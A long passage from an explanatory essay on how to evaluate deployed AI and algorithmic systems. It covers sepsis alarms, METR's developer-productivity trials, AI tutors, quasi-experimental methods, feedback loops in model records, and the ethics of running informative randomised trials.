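Suppose the developers raise the threshold to 80, which makes the alarm more precise. Patients who score below 80 now get no alert, and the trial shows how such patients fare. For patients above 80, 80% survived when the old alarm alerted staff. If staff trust the more precise alarm at least as much, at least 80% should survive with the new one. The lower bound on overall survival is therefore

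0.5 × 98% + 0.2 × 95% + 0.2 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 94.0%

Apart from sampling error, the new alarm is at least 1 percentage point better than no alarm. The data do not show whether it is better than the old alarm, because its survival rate could be anywhere from 94.0% to 96.0%. The upper figure assumes that every patient above 80 survived.

This reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first, which Chen and Oberst call performance monotonicity, is that given the same output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome for the patient. The second is that "no alert" is a neutral action, so staff who get no alert about a patient behave as they would if the hospital had no alarm.

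Suppose the developers lower the threshold to 40 instead. Nobody in either arm received an alert about a patient scoring between 40 and 60, so the trial provides no evidence of what such alerts do. Even if the new alarm performs as well as the old one, overall survival could be from 75.2% to 95.2%. The range is 20 points wide because 20% of patients are newly alerted. If the extra alerts include many false alarms, staff may also trust the alarm less when it is right about the sickest patients, which would reduce the lower bound to 49.0%.

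Chen and Oberst acknowledge that these bounds are pessimistic and suggest that in some settings researchers could assume alerts do no harm except through lost trust. With equal performance, that would narrow the range to between 94.2% and 95.2%. But the narrower range would depend mostly on that assumption, and false sepsis alarms can do harm in other ways, for instance by prompting unnecessary antibiotics.

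#### Trust, and how to check the assumptions

The theory has to account for trust because staff would soon ignore an alarm that sounded for every patient. A trial arm with such an alarm would therefore reveal little about alerts that staff believe. If the theory left out trust, it would imply that researchers could observe the effect of an alert on each kind of patient in this arm and use the results to evaluate any future alarm.

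Researchers can test whether "no alert" is neutral by comparing the outcomes of patients who score below the threshold in the two arms. If these differ by more than chance would explain, the assumption is false. It might well have failed this test in INSPIRE's pneumonia trial, since doctors in the hospitals with prompts apparently changed their prescribing even for patients who triggered none.

Testing performance monotonicity requires a trial of two models, one of which performs better. If patients for whom both models give the same output do worse under the better model, the assumption is false. Passing either test does not prove the assumption, because a small trial can miss a real difference and a future model may affect staff in a way that neither trial model did.

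Testing two models also shows how alerts affect more kinds of patient. Chen and Oberst simulate four equally large groups of patients. One trial model alerts staff to one group, and the other alerts them to two others. The simulation's settings imply that survival is 57% under the better of these models and would be at least 70% under a new model that alerted staff to all three groups. The trial could establish this even though neither of its models covered all three.

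A rival new model is more accurate, correctly predicting whether a patient will fall ill in 62.5% of cases, compared with 47.5%. It does better because it flags the patients most likely to fall ill. Neither model in the trial raised alerts for this group, so the trial data show only that survival under the rival model would be between about 36% and 63%. This range is enough to justify choosing the less accurate model. In the simulation, alerts add little benefit for the group most likely to fall ill, which could happen in a real hospital if staff were already watching those patients.

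If researchers test an extra model by dividing the same number of patients into three arms instead of two, the variance of each model's estimated effect rises by 50%.

### Using correct answers to narrow the range

In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (July 2026), Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues add information that Chen and Oberst leave out, namely whether each of the new model's predictions would have been right for the old trial's patients. Researchers can check this by running the new model on those patients. Zhang and colleagues assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.

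In the example, suppose that a quarter of the patients scoring between 40 and 60 have sepsis. Without an alert, 83% of these patients survive, as do 99% of the others in the band. An alert would be correct for the patients with sepsis, so at least 83% of them should survive with it. For the others it would be a false alarm, so at most 99% should survive. The range of possible survival rates in the band narrows from 0–100% to about 21–99%. The lower end is still very low because the assumption puts no limit on the harm a false alarm can do. The method therefore raises the lower bound most when most of the new alerts are correct.

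Zhang and colleagues also assume that greater trust helps patients when the model is right and harms them when it is wrong, and that users may trust the model more for some kinds of patient than for others. They consider Chen and Oberst's simpler assumption about trust likely to be invalid outside a narrow range of settings.

They tested the method in a simulation based on the Dane County bail data, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. The trial model raised alerts about 28% of defendants, and a model with a lower threshold did so for 80%. For the lower-threshold model, Chen and Oberst's method gave a range 0.70 wide, while the new method gave a range 0.33 wide, from 0.43 to 0.76, which contained the true value of 0.73. For a retrained model that raised alerts about 46% of defendants, the new method reduced the width from 0.36 to 0.12. The simulation shows how much the extra assumptions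 narrow the range, but not whether real judges would satisfy them, because the judges' responses were also simulated.

The method works best when researchers eventually learn the right answer for everyone. It also requires that the predictions do not influence that answer, so it would not suit an alarm that causes differential detection. Finally, it assumes that correct predictions do no harm, which can be false, for instance when a cancer detector leads to overdiagnosis.

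### When people no longer want to work without AI

A system's measured effect can change because the comparison arm changes, even if the system stays the same. The research organisation METR encountered this problem when it tried to repeat a trial with software developers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the original trial, in which 16 developers worked on large software projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had predicted that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had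 cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still be useful in other settings, and that future models might speed up the same developers.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Among those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). In February, however, METR (2026) called the data an unreliable signal of AI's effect.

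The main reason was that more developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 30% overall. If she holds back from the trial the four tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. Randomisation still makes the comparison fair for the tasks she submitted, but those tasks no longer represent her work as a whole.

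Other problems arose after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If developers give up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they complete without AI are easier than average, which makes AI look less helpful than it is. The time spent on a task also became harder to measure, because developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

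METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. The selection of developers and tasks also suggests this, but the data do not show how much larger it is. The developers' own impressions are a poor guide to its size, since in the first trial they were wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

#### Comparing one model with another

METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, which would reduce the problem of withheld tasks. But that design would probably discourage even more people from taking part, and it would give a less precise estimate.

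Another solution is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody has to work without AI, and nobody can hold back a task. But this design estimates the advantage of a newer model over an older one, on a single task that the researchers chose.

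A series of trials that each compare a new model with the previous one could make progress look slower than it is. If each of four generations of models makes people 1.3 times as fast as the one before, every trial will show a modest gain, even though people end up almost three times as fast as they began. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this kind of gradual shift a "boiling frog" problem.

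The meaning of "without AI" also varies. Another interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants. In METR's first trial, developers working without AI could still use search engines, some of which rely on AI. Several interviewees wanted researchers to state exactly which tools the comparison arm had, and to agree on standard comparison arms for common settings.

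Users' skill changes too. An interviewee at an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from a model at first, but perhaps much more after six months of learning to use such tools. This matters especially for safety research, and seven of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews examined whether AI could help people do serious harm. A trial that finds no such effect today does not show that the same model will be safe in a few years, when more people know how to use it.

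### When a platform changes the comparison arm

Researchers may not know that the comparison has changed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook users to see posts in reverse chronological order before the 2020 US election. The comparison group kept Facebook's usual algorithmic feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December. The algorithmic feed contained a 40.9% lower share of content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) quotes Guess as saying the team found "limited evidence" of effects on political attitudes and behaviour away from the platform.

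Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the comparison group had not received the usual feed throughout. During the experiment, Facebook's owner Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news was about 24% lower between 3 November and 8 March than during the rest of the year they examined.

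The randomisation is still valid. Both groups lived through the same election, so the trial gives a fair estimate of how a chronological feed differed from the feed that Facebook ran in those months. The objection is that this estimate may not apply to Facebook's algorithm in ordinary times.

The period of lower exposure covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, and the drop applied equally to the measure used by Guess and colleagues, a rough calculation puts the algorithm's usual advantage over a chronological feed at about 32% instead of 41%. However, the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the periods do not match exactly and that a surge of election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

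Guess and colleagues had preregistered their experiment, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm. The exact dates and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. As Bagchi and colleagues point out, a company that knows it is being studied could adjust its algorithm to look better. They want platforms to disclose major changes consistently. Researchers could also ask for a dated record of changes as a condition of taking part.

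### Comparing tutors in two countries

Readers often want to combine trials from different places, for instance to find out whether AI tutors work. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a preregistered trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot. The trial took place in 12 schools (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*) and enrolled 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms, 24 in each arm. The researchers asked teachers in the Gemini arm to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, 12 hours in all.

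In the intention-to-treat analysis, the tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.258 standard deviations (P = 0.029). An effect of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The P value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or very large. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the trial ended with 1,637 pupils and finished collecting data on 10 December 2025. The report came out five months later, which is quick for a trial but long enough for a developer to change its product.

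In the Turkish experiment described earlier, by contrast, a tutor based on GPT-4 had no clear effect on pupils' exam results. AI tutors may have improved between 2023 and 2025, but the trials also differed in the pupils' ages, the hours of use, the tutor's instructions and the exam. Nobody randomly assigned pupils to a country or a year, so the comparison between the two trials is observational even though each trial was randomised.

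The tutor's measured effect depends as much on the lessons in the comparison arm as on the tutor itself. Suppose pupils in two countries use the same tutor and score 60 marks on the same exam. If pupils who have ordinary lessons score 50 in one country and 58 in the other, the tutor's effect is 10 marks in the first and 2 in the second. A small effect may therefore mean that the ordinary lessons already work well.

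Researchers can adjust a result for some differences between the pupils in a trial and those elsewhere. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.4 standard deviations for good readers and 0.1 for everyone else. The average effect is 0.25 where half the pupils read well, but 0.16 where only a fifth do. Researchers can make this adjustment only if the trial measured the characteristic that matters, and it assumes that the tutor, the teachers' role and the comparison lessons stay the same.

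To find out whether a newer model teaches better, researchers would have to test it against the older one in the same schools. They could randomly assign some classrooms to each model and others to ordinary lessons. Teachers would lead the AI sessions in half of the classrooms using each model. All the pupils would take the same exam in the same month, and the researchers could separate the model's effect from the teacher's.

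## What can be learned from a deployment without randomisation?

Organisations often deploy an algorithm without randomising anyone. Some are preparing for a trial, while others consider randomisation inappropriate or switch the system on everywhere at once. Records from these deployments can reveal faults and show whether staff use the system, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it helps anyone.

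### What should come before a trial

The first stage is silent running, which can also show how many discordant cases a trial would find. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a silent run of COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis, at the University of California San Diego. Doctors reviewed its output as it arrived, and the team adjusted the algorithm to make the alerts more timely and appropriate.

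The next stage is a pilot, a small deployment in which people act on the output. It can reveal problems that a silent run can't, such as nurses never opening the screen where the alert appears. Wilder and Zhou value pilots because the team can monitor a small deployment closely, which limits the harm if the system fails, and can alter the software or measure something new as problems come up.

The same flexibility makes a pilot poor evidence of impact. If the team changes the system every week, the results do not describe any one version. The team has usually not fixed a main outcome in advance. Estimates from pilots are also imprecise. If 30 pupils try the AI tutor and 18 of them pass, the confidence interval for the pass rate runs from roughly 42% to 78%. Wilder and Zhou therefore want authors to label pilots as such and confine their main claims to whether the system was workable, what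 obstacles they met and what they will change.

Planning a trial around a pilot's apparent effect is risky for the same reason. Suppose the tutor raises the pass rate by 10 points, but by chance the pilot shows a rise of 20. The researchers would then recruit about 100 pupils per arm instead of 390, and the trial would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the true effect. A pilot is more useful for estimating how often the system changes what people do, which also affects how large the trial must be.

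Researchers have not always documented these early stages. A search of medical journals up to the end of 2020 found 23 completed or planned randomised trials of AI, covering 18 tools. It found published development studies for only ten of those tools, so readers could not look up how developers had built the other eight or how well those eight had performed before their trials.

### Before and after the launch

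The simplest way to judge a deployment is to compare outcomes before and after it. Suppose a job-training programme starts using an algorithm after month 4, and the table shows the percentage of its clients who find work:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 57 | 58 | 59 | 60 |
| Earlier trend, continued | | | | | 58 | 60 | 62 | 64 |

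The success rate was rising by 2 points a month before the algorithm's launch. An interrupted time series extends that trend to predict what would have happened without the launch. The prediction averages 61% and the observed rate averages 58.5%, so the algorithm appears to have lowered success by 2.5 points. Comparing only the averages before and after the launch, 53% and 58.5%, would suggest a gain of 5.5 points.

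The loss also depends on assuming that the programme would have kept improving by 2 points a month, which few programmes can do indefinitely. If progress would have slowed to 1 point a month without the algorithm, the results would have been the same and the algorithm's effect would be zero. Four months of earlier data aren't enough to tell which assumption is right.

A longer record makes it easier to estimate trends and seasonal patterns, but researchers still can't rule out the effect of some other change at the time of the launch, such as a new manager or a different mix of clients. The timing of the launch can also be misleading. If a hospital buys an alarm after an unusually bad month, deaths will probably fall whether or not the alarm works. Wilder and Zhou ask researchers to report at least the trend before the launch and any change in the people served.

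### Adding a comparison group

Difference-in-differences compares the change where the system was introduced with the change over the same period somewhere that did not get it. CHARTWatch, an early-warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, alerts staff in general internal medicine to patients who may die or need intensive care. The hospital's subspecialty units had no alerts. These are the unadjusted death rates, leaving out palliative patients:

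| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, with alerts | 2.1% | 1.6% | −0.5 points |
| Subspecialty units, without alerts | 2.1% | 1.9% | −0.2 points |
| Difference in differences | | | −0.3 points |

Unity Health Toronto's announcement, *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), reports a 26% reduction, which is the adjusted before-and-after figure for general medicine alone. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the adjusted difference-in-differences estimate as a 21% reduction. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from a 50% reduction to a 24% increase. The alerts may well have saved lives, but the comparison does not establish that they did, and the headline should not have presented the reduction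 as a fact.

The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption, that without the system both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the launch, although this does not prove that they would have continued to do so. In a study of 218 American nursing homes that Kosmidis and colleagues review, 16 of 18 quality measures improved more in homes whose records system included AI, but only 11 of those 16 also passed the researchers' check on earlier trends.

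Whether the assumption holds also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as proportions. Suppose the death rate falls from 10% to 8% at a hospital with an alarm and from 5% to 4% at one without. In percentage points, the alarm seems to have prevented one death per 100 patients. But the rate fell by a fifth at both hospitals, so on a proportional scale the alarm seems to have had no effect. The choice of scale matters less for CHARTWatch because both groups of units started at 2.1%.

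Finally, the system must not affect the comparison group. Kosmidis and colleagues describe a study of 396,466 patient messages in which a model moved urgent ones to the front of the nurses' queue. Using low-scoring messages as the comparison, the researchers estimated that nurses read the urgent ones 9 minutes sooner during business hours. But moving some messages forward pushes others back, so the estimate would also be 9 minutes if nurses read urgent messages 5 minutes sooner and the rest 4 minutes later.

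### Patients on either side of a threshold

Many algorithms trigger an action when a score crosses a threshold. Researchers can use a regression discontinuity design to compare similar patients on either side of the threshold who received different care. If an alarm sounds at a score of 60, patients who score 59 and 61 should be nearly alike, except that staff receive an alert about only the second.

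Gallo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to study an alert that prompted a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient. Of 9,938 patients admitted to four hospital units, they focused on 963 with scores near the threshold for the alert. According to Kosmidis and colleagues, the alert and discussion reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points. The design needs no comparison hospital and no assumption about trends, but it does assume that staff can't move scores across the threshold and that nothing else changes there. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, not to the sickest, whom the hospital may most want to help.

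### Why a model's own records mislead

Once staff act on a model's predictions, the hospital's records no longer show what would have happened without the predictions. A self-defeating prediction leads people to prevent the event it predicts. For example, if a nurse responds to a warning and the patient recovers, the warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. A self-fulfilling prediction helps bring the event about. If a model predicts that a patient will die even with intensive care, doctors may withhold that care, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction.

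Suppose one model warns that 100 patients will deteriorate, and another predicts that 100 patients will die even with intensive care:

| | If nobody acts on the prediction | After staff act on it |
|---|---|---|
| First model: patients who deteriorate | 80 | 30 |
| Second model: patients who die | 60 | 95 |

The first model spares 50 patients, but its recorded precision falls from 80% to 30%. The second leads to 35 avoidable deaths, and its precision rises from 60% to 95%. A hospital that monitored only precision would switch off the first model and keep the second.

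Retraining on these records passes the errors on to the new models. A new version of the first model would predict that such patients seldom deteriorate and would stop issuing warnings about them, although they recovered only because staff responded to the earlier warnings. A new version of the second would predict with more confidence that intensive care is futile for the kinds of patients who never received it.

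Both distortions could affect COMPOSER. Boussina and colleagues checked its accuracy every two weeks and planned to retrain it if performance dropped too far. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient had organ dysfunction and doctors ordered a blood culture and gave antibiotics for at least four days. An alert may lead to early treatment that prevents the organ dysfunction, in which case it is counted as false. An alert may also lead a doctor to order the culture and give the antibiotics when a patient's organ dysfunction has another cause, and it is then counted as correct. Researchers can't tell from the accuracy figures alone how often either happens.

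One remedy is to run the model silently for some patients, so that its predictions can't influence their outcomes. Sjövall and Persson (2022), in *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients*, did this in the standard-care arm of a Swedish trial with 305 patients. A hospital that has already launched a model everywhere could withhold a random share of its alerts, but that would be a randomised trial and would raise the ethical questions of one.

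### A sepsis model in two emergency departments

COMPOSER went live in both of the university's emergency departments on 7 December 2022. Every hour it used test results, vital signs and medical history to estimate each patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. If the risk was high, a nurse who opened the patient's record saw an alert and could notify a doctor. Earlier work had found that only about one alert in five was correct at the chosen threshold.

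Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. By itself, this fall of 0.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of 1.1.

The paper's main result is larger because it compares the 9.5% death rate with a prediction of the rate without COMPOSER. A statistical model, which was a more elaborate form of interrupted time series, made this prediction from the earlier months' data. It accounted for the season, trends, patient numbers, COVID-19 infections and how ill patients were, and predicted a death rate of 11.4%. On that basis, COMPOSER reduced the death rate by 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5), equivalent to 22 fewer deaths in five months.

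More than half of this benefit is therefore a predicted rise in deaths that did not happen. Some rise was plausible, because the period after the launch was mostly winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. But the earlier data covered only two winters, both with major COVID-19 waves. The model's estimate of the effect of winter may have included some of the harm from those waves, leading it to predict too many deaths for a milder winter. Adjusting for patients' infections would remove only part of this error if the waves also strained the hospitals.

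Differential detection is another possible explanation, since the alerts may have led doctors to identify milder cases. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it, while deaths among them stayed at about three every four days. But winter infections could also account for the extra patients, and the typical severity score did not change, which counts against differential detection.

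Staff training may also have contributed. Preparation, including teaching sessions, began about six months before the launch, and nurses continued to receive feedback afterwards. Boussina and colleagues say that no other quality-improvement programme was under way, but they had no department without COMPOSER to compare with. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

The evidence that care changed is stronger. The share of patients who received all the recommended sepsis tests and treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. The predicted figure was 48.4%, almost the same as the starting rate, so this result hardly depends on the model. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor immediately. The researchers suggest that this explains the lower death rate, but nurses probably made that choice for patients who were more obviously ill, and doctors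 might have treated those patients quickly anyway.

### Randomised evidence on sepsis models

Trials so far provide clearer evidence of faster treatment than of fewer deaths. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, which covers studies up to May 2026, includes two randomised trials of sepsis models in emergency departments. In an American trial of 598 patients, published in 2022, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. It also increased the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days from 22.5 days to 24.1. In a Thai trial of 574 patients, published in 2024, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% when they had a conventional one. Neither trial was large enough to test whether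 fewer patients died.

An older trial with 142 intensive-care patients found a death rate 12.4 percentage points lower, but an effect that large in so small a trial is probably exaggerated. In a stepped-wedge trial in four children's emergency departments, also covered by Kosmidis and colleagues, 39% of children received early sepsis treatment both when staff could see the alerts and when they could not. The alerts had no clear effect on septic shock either.

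Non-randomised studies continue to report larger benefits. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) describes a model that Korean hospitals introduced at different times. Among 8,336 admissions with sepsis, 6.7% of patients died with the system and 9.8% without it, a relative reduction of 32%. Adjusting for measured differences between the groups shrank the reduction to 22%, and unmeasured differences could account for more of it. Among all patients with alerts, clinicians did not change antibiotics significantly sooner with the system, so it is unclear how the alerts would have prevented so many deaths.

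A randomised trial could test the San Diego result directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%, it would need about 4,100 sepsis patients per arm, even if researchers could randomise patients individually. The two San Diego departments would take almost three years to enrol enough patients for both arms, but a network of ten similar departments could do it in about seven months.

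## Why do researchers owe participants an informative trial?

A randomised trial large enough to check the San Diego sepsis result would include about 8,200 patients, and doctors would treat half of them without the alarm. Researchers might also take extra blood samples or phone patients after they went home. The patients would bear these burdens partly for the sake of people who fall ill later. If the researchers design the trial so badly that nobody can learn from it, those people gain nothing. A widely held view in research ethics is that the researchers have then wronged the participants, even if none of them was harmed.

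The argument has four steps:

1. A trial exposes people to some risk, burden or lost opportunity, partly for the benefit of others.
2. Researchers may do this only if they have a good enough reason, and their reason is the knowledge that the trial will produce.
3. Some trials cannot produce useful knowledge, for instance because they are far too small.
4. Researchers who run such a trial therefore impose these costs on participants without a good enough reason.

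Researchers owe participants an informative trial even if nobody is injured. A blood donor recovers within a day, but still has grounds for complaint if the blood bank carelessly throws the donation away. A trial that finds no effect can still meet this obligation. If an alarm saves nobody in a large trial, hospitals have a good reason not to buy it.

The idea is at least as old as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which required experiments to "yield fruitful results for the good of society", as *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* notes. *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000) bases the first two of its seven requirements on it. Research must have value, meaning that its answer could improve health or knowledge, and validity, meaning that its methods can produce that answer. The other five requirements are fair selection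 of participants, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review, informed consent and respect for participants.

A carefully run trial can still lack value. Emanuel and colleagues give the example of researchers testing new anti-nausea drugs against a placebo in chemotherapy patients. Older drugs already worked to some extent, so doctors needed to know whether the new ones worked better. Patients in the placebo arm went without an effective drug for a result their doctors couldn't use.

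In 2019, Deborah Zarin, Steven Goodman and Jonathan Kimmelman named the problem of uninformative trials, whose results are "not of meaningful use for a patient, clinician, researcher, or policy maker", a definition quoted in *Scientific review of protocols to enhance informativeness of global health clinical trials*. To be informative, a trial must address an important unsettled question, have a design that can answer it and be feasible. Researchers must also analyse its data validly and report its results fully and on time. The World Medical Association took up a similar concern in its 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, its code for medical research. Principle 21 now treats rigorous design and execution as essential for avoiding research waste, according to *Appropriate statistical methods are necessary for ethical medical research* (White and Barnett, 2025).

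Wilder and Zhou apply the argument to machine learning. They say that because field experiments directly affect participants, researchers must ensure that participants' contributions "produce the maximum scientific benefit for society as a whole". They criticise a research culture that treats deployment as the end goal. Conferences reward teams for building and deploying new methods, but don't always ask for strong evidence that the methods helped anyone.

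### Promises and low-cost trials

Zarin and colleagues also call preventable uninformativeness "a serious breach of trust", because people join trials expecting to advance medicine. *Ethical care requires pragmatic care research to guide medical practice under uncertainty* objects that most patients join because they expect to benefit themselves. It concludes that doctors should design trials mainly in the participants' medical interest and treat gaining information as a secondary goal.

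The objection may be right about patients' motives, but the four steps don't depend on them. Researchers need a good reason to impose burdens on a patient, whatever she hopes to get out of the trial. This matters in trials of algorithms because the people affected may not know they are in one. If nobody told a defendant that his case number would decide whether the judge saw a risk score, then nobody promised him anything, but the researchers still needed to justify treating him differently from the next defendant.

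The argument is weaker when a trial places almost no burden on participants. Suppose a hospital is going to install an alert one ward at a time anyway, and draws lots for the order. This burdens its patients as a group no more than another order would, so a useless result hardly wrongs them. It can still waste money and mislead other hospitals.

### Before and during the trial

Before a trial starts, researchers mostly owe participants good method: a large enough sample, an outcome that matters and a published analysis plan. Registration also puts the trial on record, so others can notice if the results never appear. Researchers should also check what earlier trials found. In *Many Clinical Trials Fail to Navigate the Literature*, Sheng, Kimmelman and Zarin give the example of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery. Researchers ran 64 trials of it, although the early ones had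 already answered the question.

Once the trial is under way, researchers have to watch for harm. An independent board usually reviews the interim results, because investigators who saw them might change how they recruit or treat people. Each review also adds another chance of a false positive. If a system has no effect and the board tests at the 5% level at every review, the chance of at least one significant result is 5% with one review, 8% with two and 14% with five.

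To deal with this, researchers set a stopping rule in advance, with a stricter threshold for interim looks. One common rule is to stop early for benefit only if the P value is below 0.001, which leaves almost all of the 5% for the final analysis.

The rule for stopping a trial can be less strict for harm than for benefit. Suppose a trial of an alarm plans to enrol 4,000 patients per arm. Halfway through, 200 of 2,000 patients have died in one arm and 250 of 2,000 in the other (P = 0.012). If fewer patients died with the alarm, the trial should continue under the rule for benefit, because stopping when the estimated effect is high tends to exaggerate the benefit, and other hospitals might not trust the result. If more patients died with the alarm, the board could reasonably stop the trial, because continuing would expose patients to a probable harm just to measure it more exactly. Researchers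 could write this into the protocol by setting the threshold for harm at, say, 0.02.

The protocol should also state which comparisons the board will see. In the first kidney-alert trial, the board's four reviews did not separate results by hospital, so the board could not see the higher death rate at two of them. With software, the board can switch the system off at one site within minutes and leave it on elsewhere, which is rarely possible in drug trials.

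A trial may also need to stop because it can no longer answer its question, for example if too few people join. The Greenwall Foundation's *Preventing the initiation of, and deprioritizing the continuation of, uninformative clinical trials* describes a project on whether to consider informativeness when deciding if a trial should stop. The PROTEUS team, for instance, could have seen early that disease was rarer than they had assumed in planning the trial, using the combined figures from both arms without comparing the arms.

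### After the last participant

Emanuel and colleagues hold that exposing people to risk is justifiable only if researchers share the results, whether positive or negative. Leaving null results unpublished also distorts the published evidence. If 40 teams test a useless tutor at the 5% level, on average one will find a significant benefit. If only that team publishes, schools will read that the tutor works.

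Many researchers do not report their results, even when the law requires it. Healio's *Unpublished clinical trial results a violation of the covenant with participants* (2020) describes an analysis of 4,209 trials that were due to report results under American law by September 2019. Only 40.9% met the one-year deadline, and only 63.8% had reported at all. Compliance had not improved over the previous year and a half.

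Other researchers can learn more if they also have access to the data. Boehmer and colleagues got new evidence from an old ARMMAN trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County records to evaluate a language model that the trial had not included. Neither team asked anything more of the mothers or the defendants. Such work is possible only if the original researchers record each person's assignment, the system's output in both arms and the version that produced it, and protect people's identities when they share the data.

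Finally, Emanuel and colleagues want researchers to tell participants what the trial found. This is partly a courtesy, but participants can also use the results. In the Turkish trial, pupils who practised with GPT Base thought they had learned more than they had, so hearing the result would have given them a reason to revise without the tool.

### Does "maximum" mean maximum?

Taken literally, "maximum scientific benefit" has no limit. The Kenyan researchers could have enrolled 100,000 patients to look for rare harms, and any team can add another outcome or another year of follow-up. Each addition takes up participants' time and uses money that could fund other research. *Reconfiguring Social Value in Health Research Through the Lens of Liminality* observes that ethicists often treat social value as a threshold that a proposal must meet to be approved. On that view, a trial only has to be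 informative enough to guide somebody's decision.

That seems too lenient. Randomising the Kenyan clinical officers within each clinic would have placed no burden on patients and made the result easier to interpret. Researchers who miss such an improvement waste part of what participants gave them. The most defensible rule is that a trial must be able to guide a real decision, and researchers should then make any further improvement whose value far outweighs the added expense and risk. Steel and Wendler (2022), in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, note that adding secondary questions to a trial often makes it much more valuable for little extra cost or risk.

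Small trials can be worthwhile as part of a plan to combine their results. Four trials with 100 pupils per arm, all using the same tutor and exam, provide about as much information as one trial with 400 per arm. But Emanuel and colleagues reject the defence that somebody might later pool a small trial with others, because whether the trial is ethical cannot depend on studies that nobody has yet done.

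London and Kimmelman (2019), in *Clinical Trial Portfolios*, compare two ways of testing a drug in 1,000 patients. In the first plan, researchers run two exploratory trials with 100 patients each, then a confirmatory trial with 800 if either looks promising. In the second, they run ten exploratory trials with 100 patients each and no confirmatory trial. The first two trials may be identical in both plans, but they are more valuable in the first plan because researchers will check a promising result before doctors act on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital group can justify a small trial of an AI system if it has already planned and funded the next one, but a developer who merely hopes that others will follow up cannot.

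### When more data means more burden

Collecting more data can harm participants. If researchers store every conversation in a trial of a mental-health chatbot, they may find out why it failed some users, but a leak would expose every participant. Emanuel and colleagues require researchers to minimise risks as far as the scientific aims allow. So before collecting anything sensitive, researchers should be able to say which planned analysis needs it. They can often reduce the burden without losing much information, for instance by interviewing a random sample of participants instead of everyone.

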